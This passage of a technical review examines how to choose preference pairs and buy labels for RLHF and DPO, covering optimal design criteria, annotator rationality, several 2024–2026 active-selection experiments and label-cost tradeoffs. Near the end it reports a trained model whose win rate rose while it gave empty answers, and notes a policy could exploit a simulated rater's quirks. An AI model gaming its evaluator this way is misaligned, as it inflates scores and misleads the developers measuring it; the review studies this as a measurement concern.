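In the one-feature example, the most informative comparison has a predicted split of 92 to 8, but predicting the split requires the weight that the developer wants to estimate. The developer must therefore choose pairs using a guess at the weight. Statisticians call such a design locally optimal, a term that *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) traces to work by Herman Chernoff in 1953. If the true weight is half the guess, the chosen pairs split 77 to 23 and each label provides 58% of the information it could have. If the true weight is twice the guess, the pairs split 99 to 1 and each label provides 42%.

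*Optimal one and two-stage designs for the logistic regression model* (1995) describes one-stage designs as unsatisfactory in practice because they are so sensitive to wrong guesses. A two-stage design uses the first batch of data to plan the second. *On the robustness of locally D-optimal designs under parameter uncertainty* (2026) gives a more reassuring result for a logistic model with one factor, whose slope could vary around 3 with a standard deviation of 2.9. The design for a slope of exactly 3 was 94% as efficient as one that allowed for the uncertainty. However, the calculation treated the curve's intercept as known when choosing the design, and a result for one factor is weak evidence about models with thousands of factors.

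The developer can also avoid guessing by assuming that all the alternatives are equally good. *Optimal 2^K Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* (2019) explains that this assumption simplifies the information matrix. Every p is then 1/2, so p(1 − p) is a constant and drops out. Mukherjee and colleagues use the same simplified matrix, so they can plan every question before collecting any labels. They also tried a more adaptive version and saw no benefit for pairs.

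Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that a design without p(1 − p) need not be optimal. In their simulation with 1,000 labels, the error in the estimated weights was 1.84 without the term and 1.48 with it, compared with 3.30 for random selection. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because Mukherjee and colleagues assume that score differences never exceed 2, and within that range p(1 − p) varies by a factor of only 2.4. The term matters more in pools with many lopsided pairs, where a design without it keeps choosing pairs of very different responses with an obvious winner.

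### A limited pool of pairs

The theorem lets the developer divide labels among comparisons in any proportion, including asking the same question hundreds of times. In practice, a developer usually collects one label on each of many pairs. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, handle this by giving each pair a weight between 0 and 1, so that the weights sum to the budget. They find the best weights, keep the pairs with the largest ones, and swap pairs in and out as long as that improves the criterion. Their guarantee applies to the pairs chosen, so it accounts for any loss from rounding the weights to 0 or 1.

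Ranking several answers at once creates far more possible comparisons, since 100 answers can form about 75 million groups of five. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (2024) uses a randomized search to find a D-optimal set of groups without listing every possible group.

Choosing in batches also has a drawback, because the pairs that score highest individually may be nearly identical. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, picking 100 pairs at a time cut computing time from about 1,000 seconds to 18 but raised estimation error by 8%. Since human labeling takes far longer than the computation, smaller batches look worthwhile when annotators can wait for them.

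### Precise weights or correct rankings

All three classical criteria favor precise estimates, even where a developer has no use for the precision. Suppose the model estimates the score difference for one pair as 3, give or take 1, and for another as 0.1, give or take 0.3. G-optimality gives priority to the first pair because its interval is wider, even though only the second pair's winner is still unclear.

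Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, build a design around this distinction. Their goal is to predict the preferred response correctly for every pair in the pool. They choose the shares π to minimize

max over z of √(zᵀM⁻¹z) / |θᵀz|,

which is the uncertainty about each score difference divided by its size. A pair with a large difference can remain uncertain, while a close pair needs a precise estimate.

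The true differences are unknown, so the algorithm works in rounds. It collects labels for a first batch from a G-optimal design, fits the weights, drops every pair whose winner is clear, and designs the next batch for the remaining pairs. It then collects new labels for the whole chosen set, because the confidence bounds hold only if the labels they use did not influence the choice.

The guarantee depends on the problem at hand, unlike the worst-case bounds in earlier work. Apart from logarithmic factors and start-up costs, the number of labels grows with

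ρ* = min over π of max over z of zᵀM⁻¹z / (θᵀz)².

Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any method that always meets the goal. Their ρ* is within a factor of about 1.2 of this bound if no score difference exceeds 2, and about 7 if differences reach 4. The weak point is the first batch, which alone requires more than a million labels under their formula when there are 20 features. The experiments with this algorithm used five labels per feature instead, so the guarantee doesn't cover the version they tested.

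Zhao and Jun also propose a greedy rule for practical use, which labels the pair with the largest

(confidence width) − |estimated score difference|.

In the example above, the first pair scores 1 − 3 = −2 and the second 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so people would label the second. Zhao and Jun analyze a pool of d pairs that each depend on one feature, where every score difference is 1 except one, which has a small value ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a G-optimal method needs d/ε² labels because it measures every pair as precisely as the hardest one. The greedy rule needs d + 1/ε². For 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200.

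They tested the greedy rule on human preferences from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with fixed features from a 2-billion-parameter model and batches of 50 labels. Averaged over 50 runs, it predicted held-out choices more accurately than five other methods. D-optimal selection did well early, then leveled off, while uncertainty-targeted labeling started slowly and nearly caught up. The trained reward models then picked the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models scored the picks. The greedy rule beat every alternative at all three label budgets, but its lead over D-optimal selection was small and some confidence intervals included zero.

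One objection is that the goal counts all mistakes equally, even harmless ones between nearly equal answers. Resolving a score difference of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 labels. Once the other pairs are clear, the greedy rule would use the rest of the budget on nearly equal pairs, much like the noise-seeking learners described earlier.

Du and colleagues instead weight errors by their effect on the policy. They minimize ½ trace(GM⁻¹), where G measures how much an error in each combination of weights would change the policy's answers. Their labels come mostly from AI judges, so they also subtract the information used to estimate the judge's bias. For example, if a judge is biased toward long answers, its verdict on a pair where the better answer is also longer provides little information about what people want.

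The rule was tested on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers. The tests used 17 judges and budgets of 32 to 512 human labels. The table shows how far the resulting policy fell short of a reference fitted to separate human data.

| Selection rule | Shortfall (thousandths) | Accuracy on human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Before new labels | 8.86 | 57.8% |
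| Most uncertain | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.2% |
| Du and colleagues' rule | 1.99 | 58.3% |

Labeling the most uncertain pairs produced a worse policy than adding no new labels. D-optimal selection halved the shortfall of random selection, but accuracy on real human choices barely changed. The reward used only two features, which suits optimal design and probably limited how accurate any selection rule could get.

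### Choosing who answers

Annotators also differ in how much their labels reveal. Liu and colleagues give each annotator a rationality parameter β for each type of question, which multiplies the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula. A larger β means that the person picks the higher-scoring response more consistently. The information in the label becomes

β²p(1 − p)zzᵀ, with p = 1 / (1 + exp(−βθᵀz)).

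The algorithm evaluates every combination of conversation and annotator, picks the one that increases det(M) most, and updates the weights with the new label.

A less rational annotator (one with a lower β) can provide more information about an easy pair. On a close pair, with a score difference of 0.5, an annotator with β = 2 provides more than three times as much information as one with β = 1. On an easier pair, with a difference of 2, the annotator with β = 1 provides about 50% more. The annotator with β = 2 picks the better answer to the easier pair 98% of the time, which shows that it is better but not by how much, while the annotator with β = 1 picks it 88% of the time, and the occasional mistakes reveal the size of the difference. If annotators charge different rates, a developer can divide the information by the price and send easy pairs to those who charge less.

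Liu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't leave legal questions to lawyers alone. This conclusion goes further than the model supports, because the model assumes that everyone applies the same weights and that people differ only in how consistently they apply them. A layperson who is impressed by a confident tone has different weights, so more labels from that person would make the estimate more precise but still wrong.

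In the simulation with 1,000 labels, choosing both conversations and annotators reduced the estimation error to 1.25, compared with 1.48 for choosing only conversations and 2.16 for choosing only annotators. A second test used 5,000 labels and 3,072 features from PRISM, a dataset that records who gave each rating. Each reward model picked the best of two to four answers to each question and was scored by the human ratings of its picks. With batches of 50, joint selection averaged 69.7, only one point above random selection at 68.7. Using optimal design to choose only conversations averaged 68.4, slightly worse than random selection. Joint selection also needed estimates of β for 14 groups of annotators on 22 topics, and a developer without earlier preference data would have to buy the labels for those estimates too.

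## Do uncertainty-targeted labels beat random ones in RLHF?

Most of the optimal-design experiments used fixed text features and existing labels. In RLHF, the policy changes during training, which changes the responses available for labeling. Two papers from early 2026 tested ways of choosing pairs under these conditions and reached opposite conclusions. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) matched ordinary RLHF with less than a tenth of the labels. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from a selection rule that made each training cycle take 20 times as long. The two teams chose very different kinds of pairs and used the labels differently, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

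### Measuring what a reward model has yet to learn

A predicted split of 50–50 can reflect real disagreement among people, which more labels won't remove, or a shortage of data, which more labels will fix. An epistemic neural network separates the two by producing many predictions for each pair. It takes an extra input called an epistemic index, and each value of the index gives a different reward function compatible with the labels so far. It is usually built as an ensemble of small networks on top of a shared language model.

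Suppose the ensemble has 100 members. If all of them predict 50% for a pair, the variance of their predictions is zero, and a label is unlikely to change much. If half predict 10% and the other half 90%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and a label will be strong evidence against one half or the other. Selecting pairs by average prediction alone treats these two pairs the same, while selecting by variance favors the second. Selecting by variance also gives low priority to pairs of near-identical responses, since every member predicts about 50% for them.

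Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues tried this with an ensemble of ten in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024). Google's Gemini Nano, which stayed unchanged throughout, wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and a selection rule picked two for a simulated rater to compare. To measure progress, the team used the reward model to pick the best of 100 responses to each new prompt, then checked how often the simulated rater preferred that pick to an ordinary response.

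Infomax, which chooses the pair with the highest variance, did very well early on but later fell far behind the best method, double Thompson sampling. This may be because infomax kept requesting labels for responses that earlier labels had shown to be poor. Double Thompson sampling draws two members of the ensemble at random and sends the rater each one's top-scoring response. With about 3,000 labels, it reached the win rate that unselected pairs reached with 30,000.

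### Google DeepMind's tenfold saving

The 2026 experiments trained the policy as well. It started as a version of Google's Gemma with 9 billion parameters that had learned from example answers but had not gone through RLHF. The team had 200,000 training prompts and used them in batches of 64, with one comparison per prompt. They compared four algorithms:

- Offline RLHF collects all its comparisons on responses from the starting model, then fits a reward model, and then trains the policy.
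- Periodic RLHF works in rounds of 400 batches, or 25,600 labels. Each round collects comparisons on the latest policy's responses and retrains both models from their starting points on all the labels so far.
- Online RLHF updates both models after every batch. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the rater compares two of them picked at random.
- Information-directed exploration also updates after every batch, but the rater compares the two responses, out of the same 16, whose predicted preference varies most across an ensemble.

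The ensemble has 100 members, each of which adds the outputs of two small networks to the reward model's main score. The first network has fixed random weights, and the second learns from the labels. Training pulls the members' total scores together where there are many labels, but the random differences remain where there are few, so the scores vary more there. The small networks increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

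Sixteen responses form 120 pairs, many of which are not worth labeling. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to say whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest is "positive" and "Neutral." Random selection will often pick a pair like the first, especially when the prompt has a short answer.

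The measure of success was the win rate, defined as the average probability that the simulated rater prefers the trained policy's answer to the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. Information-directed exploration reached the same win rate with fewer than 20,000 labels as offline RLHF did with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues say that earlier work on active exploration reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five, on a much narrower range of prompts.

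### How much of the saving comes from selection?

Offline RLHF differs from the winning algorithm in more than how it chooses pairs for the rater. Its labels all describe responses from the starting model, which become less relevant as the policy improves. It also trains the policy on random pairs of responses, whereas the two online algorithms mostly use the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest out of 16. At every step, the online algorithms also train on 64 more prompts that are unlabeled. They would keep these advantages even if the rater always compared random pairs.

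The online algorithms also depend on a small change to the training rule. For each pair, the ordinary rule changes the probability of a response in proportion to p − 1/2, where p is its predicted chance of beating the other response. Earlier online methods improved under this rule for a while and then deteriorated sharply. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant ε, which they call an affirmative nudge, to p − 1/2. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate also avoided the deterioration, but both gave worse results.

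Comparing online RLHF with information-directed exploration is the fairest test of selection, because both use the same number of responses and update equally often. Information-directed exploration has a larger output network in its reward model, but the team found that this didn't help the other algorithms. Periodic RLHF is a less useful comparison at 20,000 labels because it is still in its first round and has collected the same kind of data as offline RLHF.

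The paper quantifies only the total saving. According to a newsletter review, The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, the plotted win rates show that online and periodic RLHF help but don't close the gap. Selection therefore seems to add something to online updating, but a developer who already trains online should expect it to cut the number of labels needed by less than a factor of ten.

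### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that their algorithm, with a million labels, would match offline RLHF with a billion. They fitted a curve to the win rates of each method,

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of labels, a is the number at which the win rate would be 50%, and b sets how fast the remaining losses shrink. To find the saving at any point, they read off the win rate on one curve and looked up how many labels the other curve needs to reach it.

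Under these curves, the number of offline labels needed to match n labels of the new method grows as n raised to the ratio of the new method's b to the offline method's b. That ratio is about 2.2 if 20,000 new-method labels match 200,000 offline labels and a million match a billion. If it were 1.8, a million new-method labels would match only about 230 million offline labels. The estimate of a billion also depends on the offline curve holding for 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment used.

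The formula also assumes that both win rates eventually approach 100%. In the 2024 experiments, every method's win rate appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the reward model's limited capacity. If the new algorithm leveled off before a million labels, the projected saving would be too high. If only offline RLHF leveled off, no number of offline labels would be enough to match the new algorithm, and the ratio would be undefined.

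Very high win rates are also hard to learn from, because comparisons with an obvious winner provide little information. *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration* argues that earlier online algorithms, whether they explored actively or passively, needed exponentially more labels as the range of rewards grew. It says this matters for questions with objectively correct answers, for example, and proposes an algorithm for which the number of labels needed grows only polynomially. A thousandfold saving is possible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for a tenfold saving.

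### No consistent gain in online DPO

Oh and colleagues used an online form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt, an AI judge compares the selected pairs, and the policy trains on the verdicts. Both selection methods had the same labeling budget and 625 training steps. They tested four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and ran each experiment with three random seeds.

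The active rule has two stages. The first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, meaning those where the policy's own responses have the lowest average log-probability. A response's log-probability is a sum over all its words, so this stage tends to favor prompts that call for long answers. The second stage computes the reward the policy implicitly assigns to each response, based on how much more probable the response has become since training began, and keeps the pairs whose responses differ most in this reward.

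The paper calls this rule uncertainty-based, but the second stage favors pairs whose winner the policy already predicts with confidence. The rule follows work by William Muldrew and colleagues (2024), and sources differ on whether their method chooses pairs with high or low certainty. *CoAct* (2026), which uses it as a baseline, describes it as choosing the pairs with the lowest certainty. The negative result is therefore weak evidence against choosing pairs on which an ensemble disagrees.

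The paper reports 27 comparisons between the active rule and random selection, across three datasets and several judges. Three of the judges are reward models: DeBERTa, a deliberately weak choice; Skywork, a strong model; and Beaver, which specializes in safety.

| Judge | Comparisons | Random selection had the higher win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9 | 7 |
| Skywork | 9 | 4 |
| Beaver | 3 | 0 |
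| GPT-5 family | 6 | 6 |

Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. The GPT-5 results are more consistent. With the full GPT-5 as both annotator and evaluator, a 7-billion-parameter model won 54.7% of comparisons against its starting version after random selection (standard deviation 0.1 points) and 49.0% after active selection (0.9 points), so active selection did not improve the model.

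The active rule looked best at preventing collapses on Gemma-2B when the goal was harmlessness. The table shows the percentage-point change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Judge | Random selection | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
| DeBERTa | −12.35 ± 14.08 | −0.39 ± 0.84 |

The large standard deviations suggest that some runs failed badly while others were fine. For example, one loss of about 28 points among three runs would produce roughly the numbers in the first row. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection may reduce variance when training is fragile, but their other results make this less convincing. With instruction-following data and the Skywork judge, Gemma-2B lost more than nine points on average under both methods. With the same data and the DeBERTa judge, a Llama model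 lost 9.4 points under active selection and gained 1.1 under random selection. Three seeds are too few to estimate how often a rare failure happens.

### Uncertain pairs and lopsided pairs

A third set of experiments compared several rules for choosing response pairs in the same pipeline. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, answer the prompts of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. An ensemble estimated each response's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. A selection rule then picked one pair of responses per prompt, and an AI judge scored both from 1 to 5 on criteria such as truthfulness.

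The team used each resulting dataset both to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and to train a reward model. The quality gap in the table is the average difference between the judge's scores for the preferred and rejected responses. The last two columns show the gain in average benchmark score over the untrained starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Selection rule | Quality gap | Gain from fine-tuning | Gain in reward model |
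|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.96 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain (infomax) | 0.51 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.27 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | 2.78 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | 1.63 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 in fine-tuning and 0.02 in reward modeling as significant. By that standard, infomax was worse than random selection for fine-tuning and about level with it for reward modeling. It mostly picked responses from small, old models, whose quality was erratic and so hard to predict. Double Thompson sampling found excellent responses but paired them with others that were almost as good.

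The team's own rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, both look for pairs of responses that differ greatly in quality. DRTS draws a plausible score for every response and picks the response with the highest, then draws new scores and picks the response with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response would be most likely to beat the other if the ensemble's uncertainty were resolved in its favor and against the other. Models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs outperformed models fine-tuned on 60,000 random ones, which is the basis for the paper's claim of equal results with one-sixth of the data.

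The advantage for reward models is less certain. In a stability test with five seeds, DRTS gained 0.277 on average and DeltaUCB 0.282, about the same as random selection's 0.278 in the main experiment. Their fine-tuning gains in that test were 0.114 and 0.101, still more than twice random selection's gain. The training method also matters. Random pairs did much better with IPO and SimPO than with DPO, although they needed large datasets to do so.

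The one-sixth figure also leaves out the large set of preferences used to train the existing Skywork reward model on which the ensemble is built. A developer with a new task and no such model would have to buy labels before the selection rule became useful. Asghari and colleagues started from an ordinary language model with untrained output networks, so their count doesn't omit an earlier preference dataset.

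DeltaQwen poses the biggest problem for the idea of saving labels by choosing them well. It pairs a response from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters with one from a 32-billion-parameter model, and assumes that the larger model's response is better. It uses no labels, yet it produced the best fine-tuned model in the table. When the gap in quality is this large, the better response is usually predictable, so a developer who spends $10 to label such a pair may only confirm what they could have assumed. But the reward model trained on DeltaQwen's data did far worse than one trained on random pairs, and DeltaQwen's fine-tuning advantage shrank considerably under IPO and SimPO.

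Oh and colleagues also chose pairs with large differences and gained nothing, probably because they measured the difference with the policy's implicit reward. A large difference there means that the policy has already learned to favor one response. If it gives that response a 95% chance of winning and the judge agrees, the DPO update has only a twentieth of its maximum weight. Melikidze and colleagues measured the difference with a separate reward model, and their policy hadn't yet trained on any preferences, so it could still learn from these pairs.

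### Choosing prompts by preference variance

The same preference for clear differences appears in Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, but at the level of prompts. The method generates several responses to a prompt and uses a reward model to predict the winner of every pair. The preference variance of the prompt is

PVar(x) = Var[P(y beats y′)],

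taken over random pairs of responses y and y′. Each pair counts in both orders, so the average prediction is always 1/2, and the variance measures how far the predictions lie from 50%. A prompt where every pair has a 50–50 split has a variance of zero. If every pair splits 73–27, the variance is 0.05, and if every pair splits 99–1, it is 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25.

Both methods compute a variance, but they can rank the same material in opposite ways. If a prompt produces one excellent answer and one terrible one, and all 100 members of an ensemble agree on which is better, the ensemble variance for the pair is close to zero while the preference variance of the prompt is high. Asghari and colleagues would leave that pair unlabeled, whereas Guo and colleagues would keep the prompt.

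The argument for high preference variance rests on a bound on the gradient, the vector that determines how the policy's parameters change:

size of the DPO gradient for prompt x ≤ C × PVar(x)^(1/3),

where C depends on the policy and the length of the responses. The proof splits the pairs into those with predictions near 50% and those with lopsided predictions. Pairs near 50% contribute little to the gradient when averaged over both possible outcomes, and a prompt with low variance can't have many lopsided pairs. The bound shows that low-variance prompts produce small updates. It doesn't show that high-variance prompts produce large ones, or that a larger update improves the policy.

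In the experiments, training on the highest-variance half of the prompts gave slightly better results than training on a random half. Across two models and two datasets, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points higher. A reward model supplied the labels, taking the response it scored highest as the winner and the one it scored lowest as the loser.

Guo and colleagues then trained a model on the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts, using the dataset's own labels. It reached a length-adjusted win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for a model trained on the whole dataset. Like the weighted-selection experiments of 2008, this one didn't include a random sample of the same size. The model trained on the whole dataset did no better at the end of training than it had 64% of the way through, so a random 10% might have come close too.

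### What the labels train

The results are more consistent when we separate the labels that train a reward model from the pairs that train a policy. A reward model has to predict human choices outside its training data, so labels on pairs where the models in its ensemble disagree should help. DPO trains a policy toward one response and away from another, and the signal is clearer when one is much worse.

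Asghari and colleagues label the pairs with the most ensemble variance and use them to train the reward model. The reward model scores all 16 responses, and without any extra labels, the policy trains largely on the highest and lowest of these. Updating the policy without a reward model improved on offline RLHF but was not competitive with their main online method. In the experiments by Melikidze and colleagues, infomax used uncertain pairs directly for DPO, and the fine-tuned model's performance suffered but the reward model's did not.

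This explanation leaves open why infomax faded in 2024 and then succeeded in 2026 under a different name. One likely reason is that the policy didn't change in the earlier experiments, so the 100 candidate responses always included many poor ones. In the later experiments, the candidates came from an improving policy, so pairs with high ensemble uncertainty were more likely to involve answers the policy might give. Nobody has tested this by holding the ensemble and the labels fixed and varying only the source of the responses.

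Developers therefore have more reason to try ensemble-based selection when they train a reward model online than when they train the policy directly on the labels. For DPO, the evidence favors random pairs over uncertain ones. If a reliable reward model is available to find pairs in which one response is clearly better, the evidence favors those over both.

### Labels saved and points gained

The two sides also measure success differently. Asghari and colleagues count the labels needed to reach a given win rate, while Oh and colleagues compare win rates at a fixed number of labels. If win rate improves slowly with more labels, a modest difference in win rate can correspond to a very large difference in the number of labels needed.

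As an invented example, suppose that b in the formula above is 0.1 for offline RLHF, and that its win rate is 70% with 20,000 labels. Ten times as many labels would multiply the losses by 10^(−0.1), or 0.79, and so raise the win rate to 76%. A method that reached 76% with 20,000 labels could be described as needing a tenth as many labels, though its win rate would be only six percentage points higher than that of offline RLHF with the same number. In several of the comparisons by Oh and colleagues, the standard deviation between seeds was more than six points.

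The difference in units can't explain the whole disagreement, though. In the tests with GPT-5 models on instruction-following data, random selection led by 4 to 7 points, with standard deviations of 3 points or less. Converted to labels in the same way, that lead would mean random selection saves a large number of labels.

A win rate can also rise while the model becomes useless. Oh and colleagues report that one Gemma-2B run trained with the Beaver judge ended up giving empty responses to all 16 sampled prompts, while its win rate rose above 70%, so they also checked benchmark accuracy. In the DeepMind paper, the win rate is the only quantitative measure of quality, and the same simulated rater supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts. A policy that had learned that rater's peculiarities would therefore get a higher win rate for it.

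### The price of choosing

The strongest practical objection to active selection is the time it takes. Oh and colleagues found that one cycle of choosing pairs and training on them took 8.95 seconds with random selection and 180.93 seconds with active selection on an Nvidia H200. They conclude that the benefit is too small to justify the overhead.

That conclusion depends on what a label costs. If an hour on the processor costs $4, the extra 172 seconds cost about $0.19. An AI verdict in the running example costs $0.10, so selection would nearly triple the price if every label needed its own cycle. An expert label costs $10. Selecting 2,000 expert labels one per cycle would cost about $380, or 2% of the $20,000 budget, and saving 40 labels would cover that. Selecting them in batches of 64 would cost about $6.

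Under the rule of Asghari and colleagues, the policy writes 16 responses for every labeled pair, compared with two under plain sampling, although the extra responses also help to train the policy. Melikidze and colleagues generated answers from all 30 models for every prompt and say this took substantial computation. They suggest choosing which models to query before generating anything, and found that a smaller but more diverse pool could remain competitive.

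With human raters, delay may be a bigger problem than computing. Updating after every batch of 64 splits 20,000 labels into 313 rounds, each of which must finish before the next begins. Collection would take 13 days around the clock if people needed an hour per batch, and more than ten months if they needed a day. A simulated rater answers almost immediately, so this delay did not arise in the experiments. Larger batches would shorten the wait but lose some of the benefit of updating often.

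### Simulated raters

None of these experiments asked people to label the pairs that the rules selected. The DeepMind teams got their labels from reward models built on Gemini and trained on human preferences. Oh and colleagues used reward models and GPT-5 models as labelers, and Melikidze and colleagues used Qwen 3 with 235 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues describe the UltraFeedback labels in their 10% experiment as human annotations, but Melikidze and colleagues describe the dataset as synthetic, with responses scored by an AI judge.

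Simulated raters can be noisy. In the 2024 experiments, the simulator gave the same pair the same label twice about 62% of the time, as it would if it picked the more popular response roughly three times in four. At that noise level, worst-case theory guarantees only about a fourfold saving. But the noise is unusually orderly because both DeepMind simulators draw their choices from the Bradley-Terry model, which the reward model also assumes. This leaves room for larger savings. The 2024 simulator matched real human choices about 75% of the time, so it captured much of what people prefer, but by no means all.

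People can differ from the model in ways that hurt selection in particular. If groups of raters want different things, the labels on a high-variance pair will depend on who is working that day. The selected pairs may also take longer to judge than random ones, but every label uses the same share of the budget in the simulations.

Optimal-design experiments by Zhao and Jun and by Liu and colleagues provide the closest evidence from human judgments. They reused choices and ratings people had already given, and their gains over random selection were much smaller than tenfold, although the policies never changed during labeling.

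A direct test would train two policies online from the same starting model, with people comparing random pairs for one and high-variance pairs for the other. With 20,000 labels per policy at $1 to $10 each, the training labels would cost $40,000 to $400,000, less than the small industry data contract that Lambert describes. People who had not labeled the training data would then make 2,000 comparisons of the two policies' answers, enough to estimate the difference in win rate to within about two percentage points.

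## How many human labels should go into building an AI judge?

In the selection experiments, every label in a run came from one source at one price. Developers can also buy a few labels from experts, many cheaper ones from a model, or some of each. Mallen and Belrose measured which mixture gives the most accurate classifier for a given budget.

### Cheap labels, correct labels, or both

Mallen and Belrose priced a correct label at $1 and a weak label, one from a small and fallible model, at $0.10. The dollar is only a unit for comparing costs here, since a specialist's label can cost far more. The weak labels came from a 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen-1.5. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 to answer yes-or-no questions adapted from standard language tests, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is right. The training used weak labels first, then correct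 labels for a separate set of questions.

Averaged over five tests, the model did best with only weak labels at budgets up to $64, a mix of weak and correct labels at $256 to $512, and only correct labels at $1,024 and above. The paper calls these three regimes quantity-dominant, mixed and quality-dominant.

With $64, a developer can't buy enough labels of either kind to finish training the model, and ten weak labels that are mostly right help more than one that is certainly right. Once the model has learned what it can from weak labels, a dollar is better spent on a correct one. With a large enough budget, the developer can buy enough correct labels to finish training without weak ones.

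The table shows the accuracy of the basic method and two variations, averaged over three of the tests. The last column gives the share of weak labels in the basic method's best mixture.

| Budget | Basic method | Two examples in the prompt | Uncertainty-targeted | Weak share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 63% | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 75% | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 77% | 79% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 82% | 30% |
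| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | 87% | 0% |

The shares are percentages of labels, not of money. With a budget of $257, a 90% share of weak labels means about 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones, and each kind takes up roughly half the budget. With a budget of $1,025, a 30% share means about 420 weak labels, which use only 4% of the money.

The uncertainty-targeted version, which chose which questions got correct labels after the weak stage, gained two points at $257 and nothing at any other budget. With three runs per method and standard deviations of one to three points, the gain could be due to chance. Putting two worked examples in the prompt added five points at $65, and it made little difference whether their labels were correct.

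The exact share of weak labels may not matter much. At a budget of $1,025, the uncertainty-targeted version reached 82% accuracy with 90% weak labels, and the basic method reached the same accuracy with 30%.

Random mistakes alone would probably not make correct labels the better purchase at high budgets. If a labeler is right with probability q and errs at random, each of its labels is worth very roughly (2q − 1)² of a correct one. At 85% accuracy that is 0.49, so at a tenth of the price weak labels would be better value at any budget. But a small model tends to get the same kinds of questions wrong, and the larger model learns those mistakes too, which buying more weak labels doesn't fix. When Mallen and Belrose used a better labeler, with 4 billion parameters, weak labels did better on their own and the advantage of mixing them with correct labels shrank. Changing the price of weak labels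 had little effect on the overall pattern.

Larger models needed far fewer correct labels. On questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, 256 or even 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out what the 8-billion-parameter Llama knew, but they brought out most of what the 70-billion version knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten correct labels, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepted. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence that the mixed regime occurs at lower budgets in larger models. GPT-4o-mini's result may also reflect optimizations in OpenAI's service or earlier training that made MMLU especially easy for it.

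If the same thresholds applied to the running example, where $20,000 buys 2,000 expert labels, the developer would spend everything on experts. They may not apply, because these tests cover knowledge that the model mostly has already. A few dozen examples can be enough to make it answer unrelated questions correctly, so Mallen and Belrose describe the process as eliciting knowledge rather than teaching it. A model has also read text written to many standards of tone, caution and detail, and the labels have to show which ones the developer wants. The experiments don't establish how many labels that takes.

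### What it costs to train the labeler

The $0.10 price of a weak label leaves out the 8,000 correct labels that Mallen and Belrose used to train the small model, which then labeled up to 50,500 new examples. At $1 each, those 8,000 labels would have cost almost twice the largest budget in the table, and that budget was enough to reach 87% accuracy without any weak labels. Their cost would add $0.16 to the price of each weak label if spread over 50,500 of them, but more than $6 if spread over the 1,200 in the best $257 mixture.

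This affects anyone who trains a proxy reward model, which learns from a small set of expert labels and then labels many more pairs in the experts' place. A developer who already has a usable labeler, such as a general-purpose model that needs only a prompt, is unaffected.

The rule of thumb for random mistakes gives a rough limit on how many extra seed labels to buy. Suppose they would raise the proxy's agreement rate from 80% to 85%. Each proxy label would then be worth 0.49 of a correct one instead of 0.36, which is as good as having 36% more proxy labels. If the developer plans to buy 100,000 proxy labels at $0.10 each, another 36% would cost $3,600, the price of 360 expert labels. It therefore makes sense to buy up to 360 extra seed labels for this improvement. If the developer plans to buy only 10,000 proxy labels, the limit is 36.

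A trained reward model may cost much less than $0.10 per label. The limit then falls in proportion to the cost, because the developer can offset random mistakes by collecting more of the model's labels. Systematic mistakes raise the limit again, because they remain however many labels the developer collects.

Mallen and Belrose's results for larger models also suggest building the proxy on the largest model the developer can afford to run. A large model may need only a few hundred seed labels where a small one would need thousands, although each proxy label will cost more.

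### The number of things to learn

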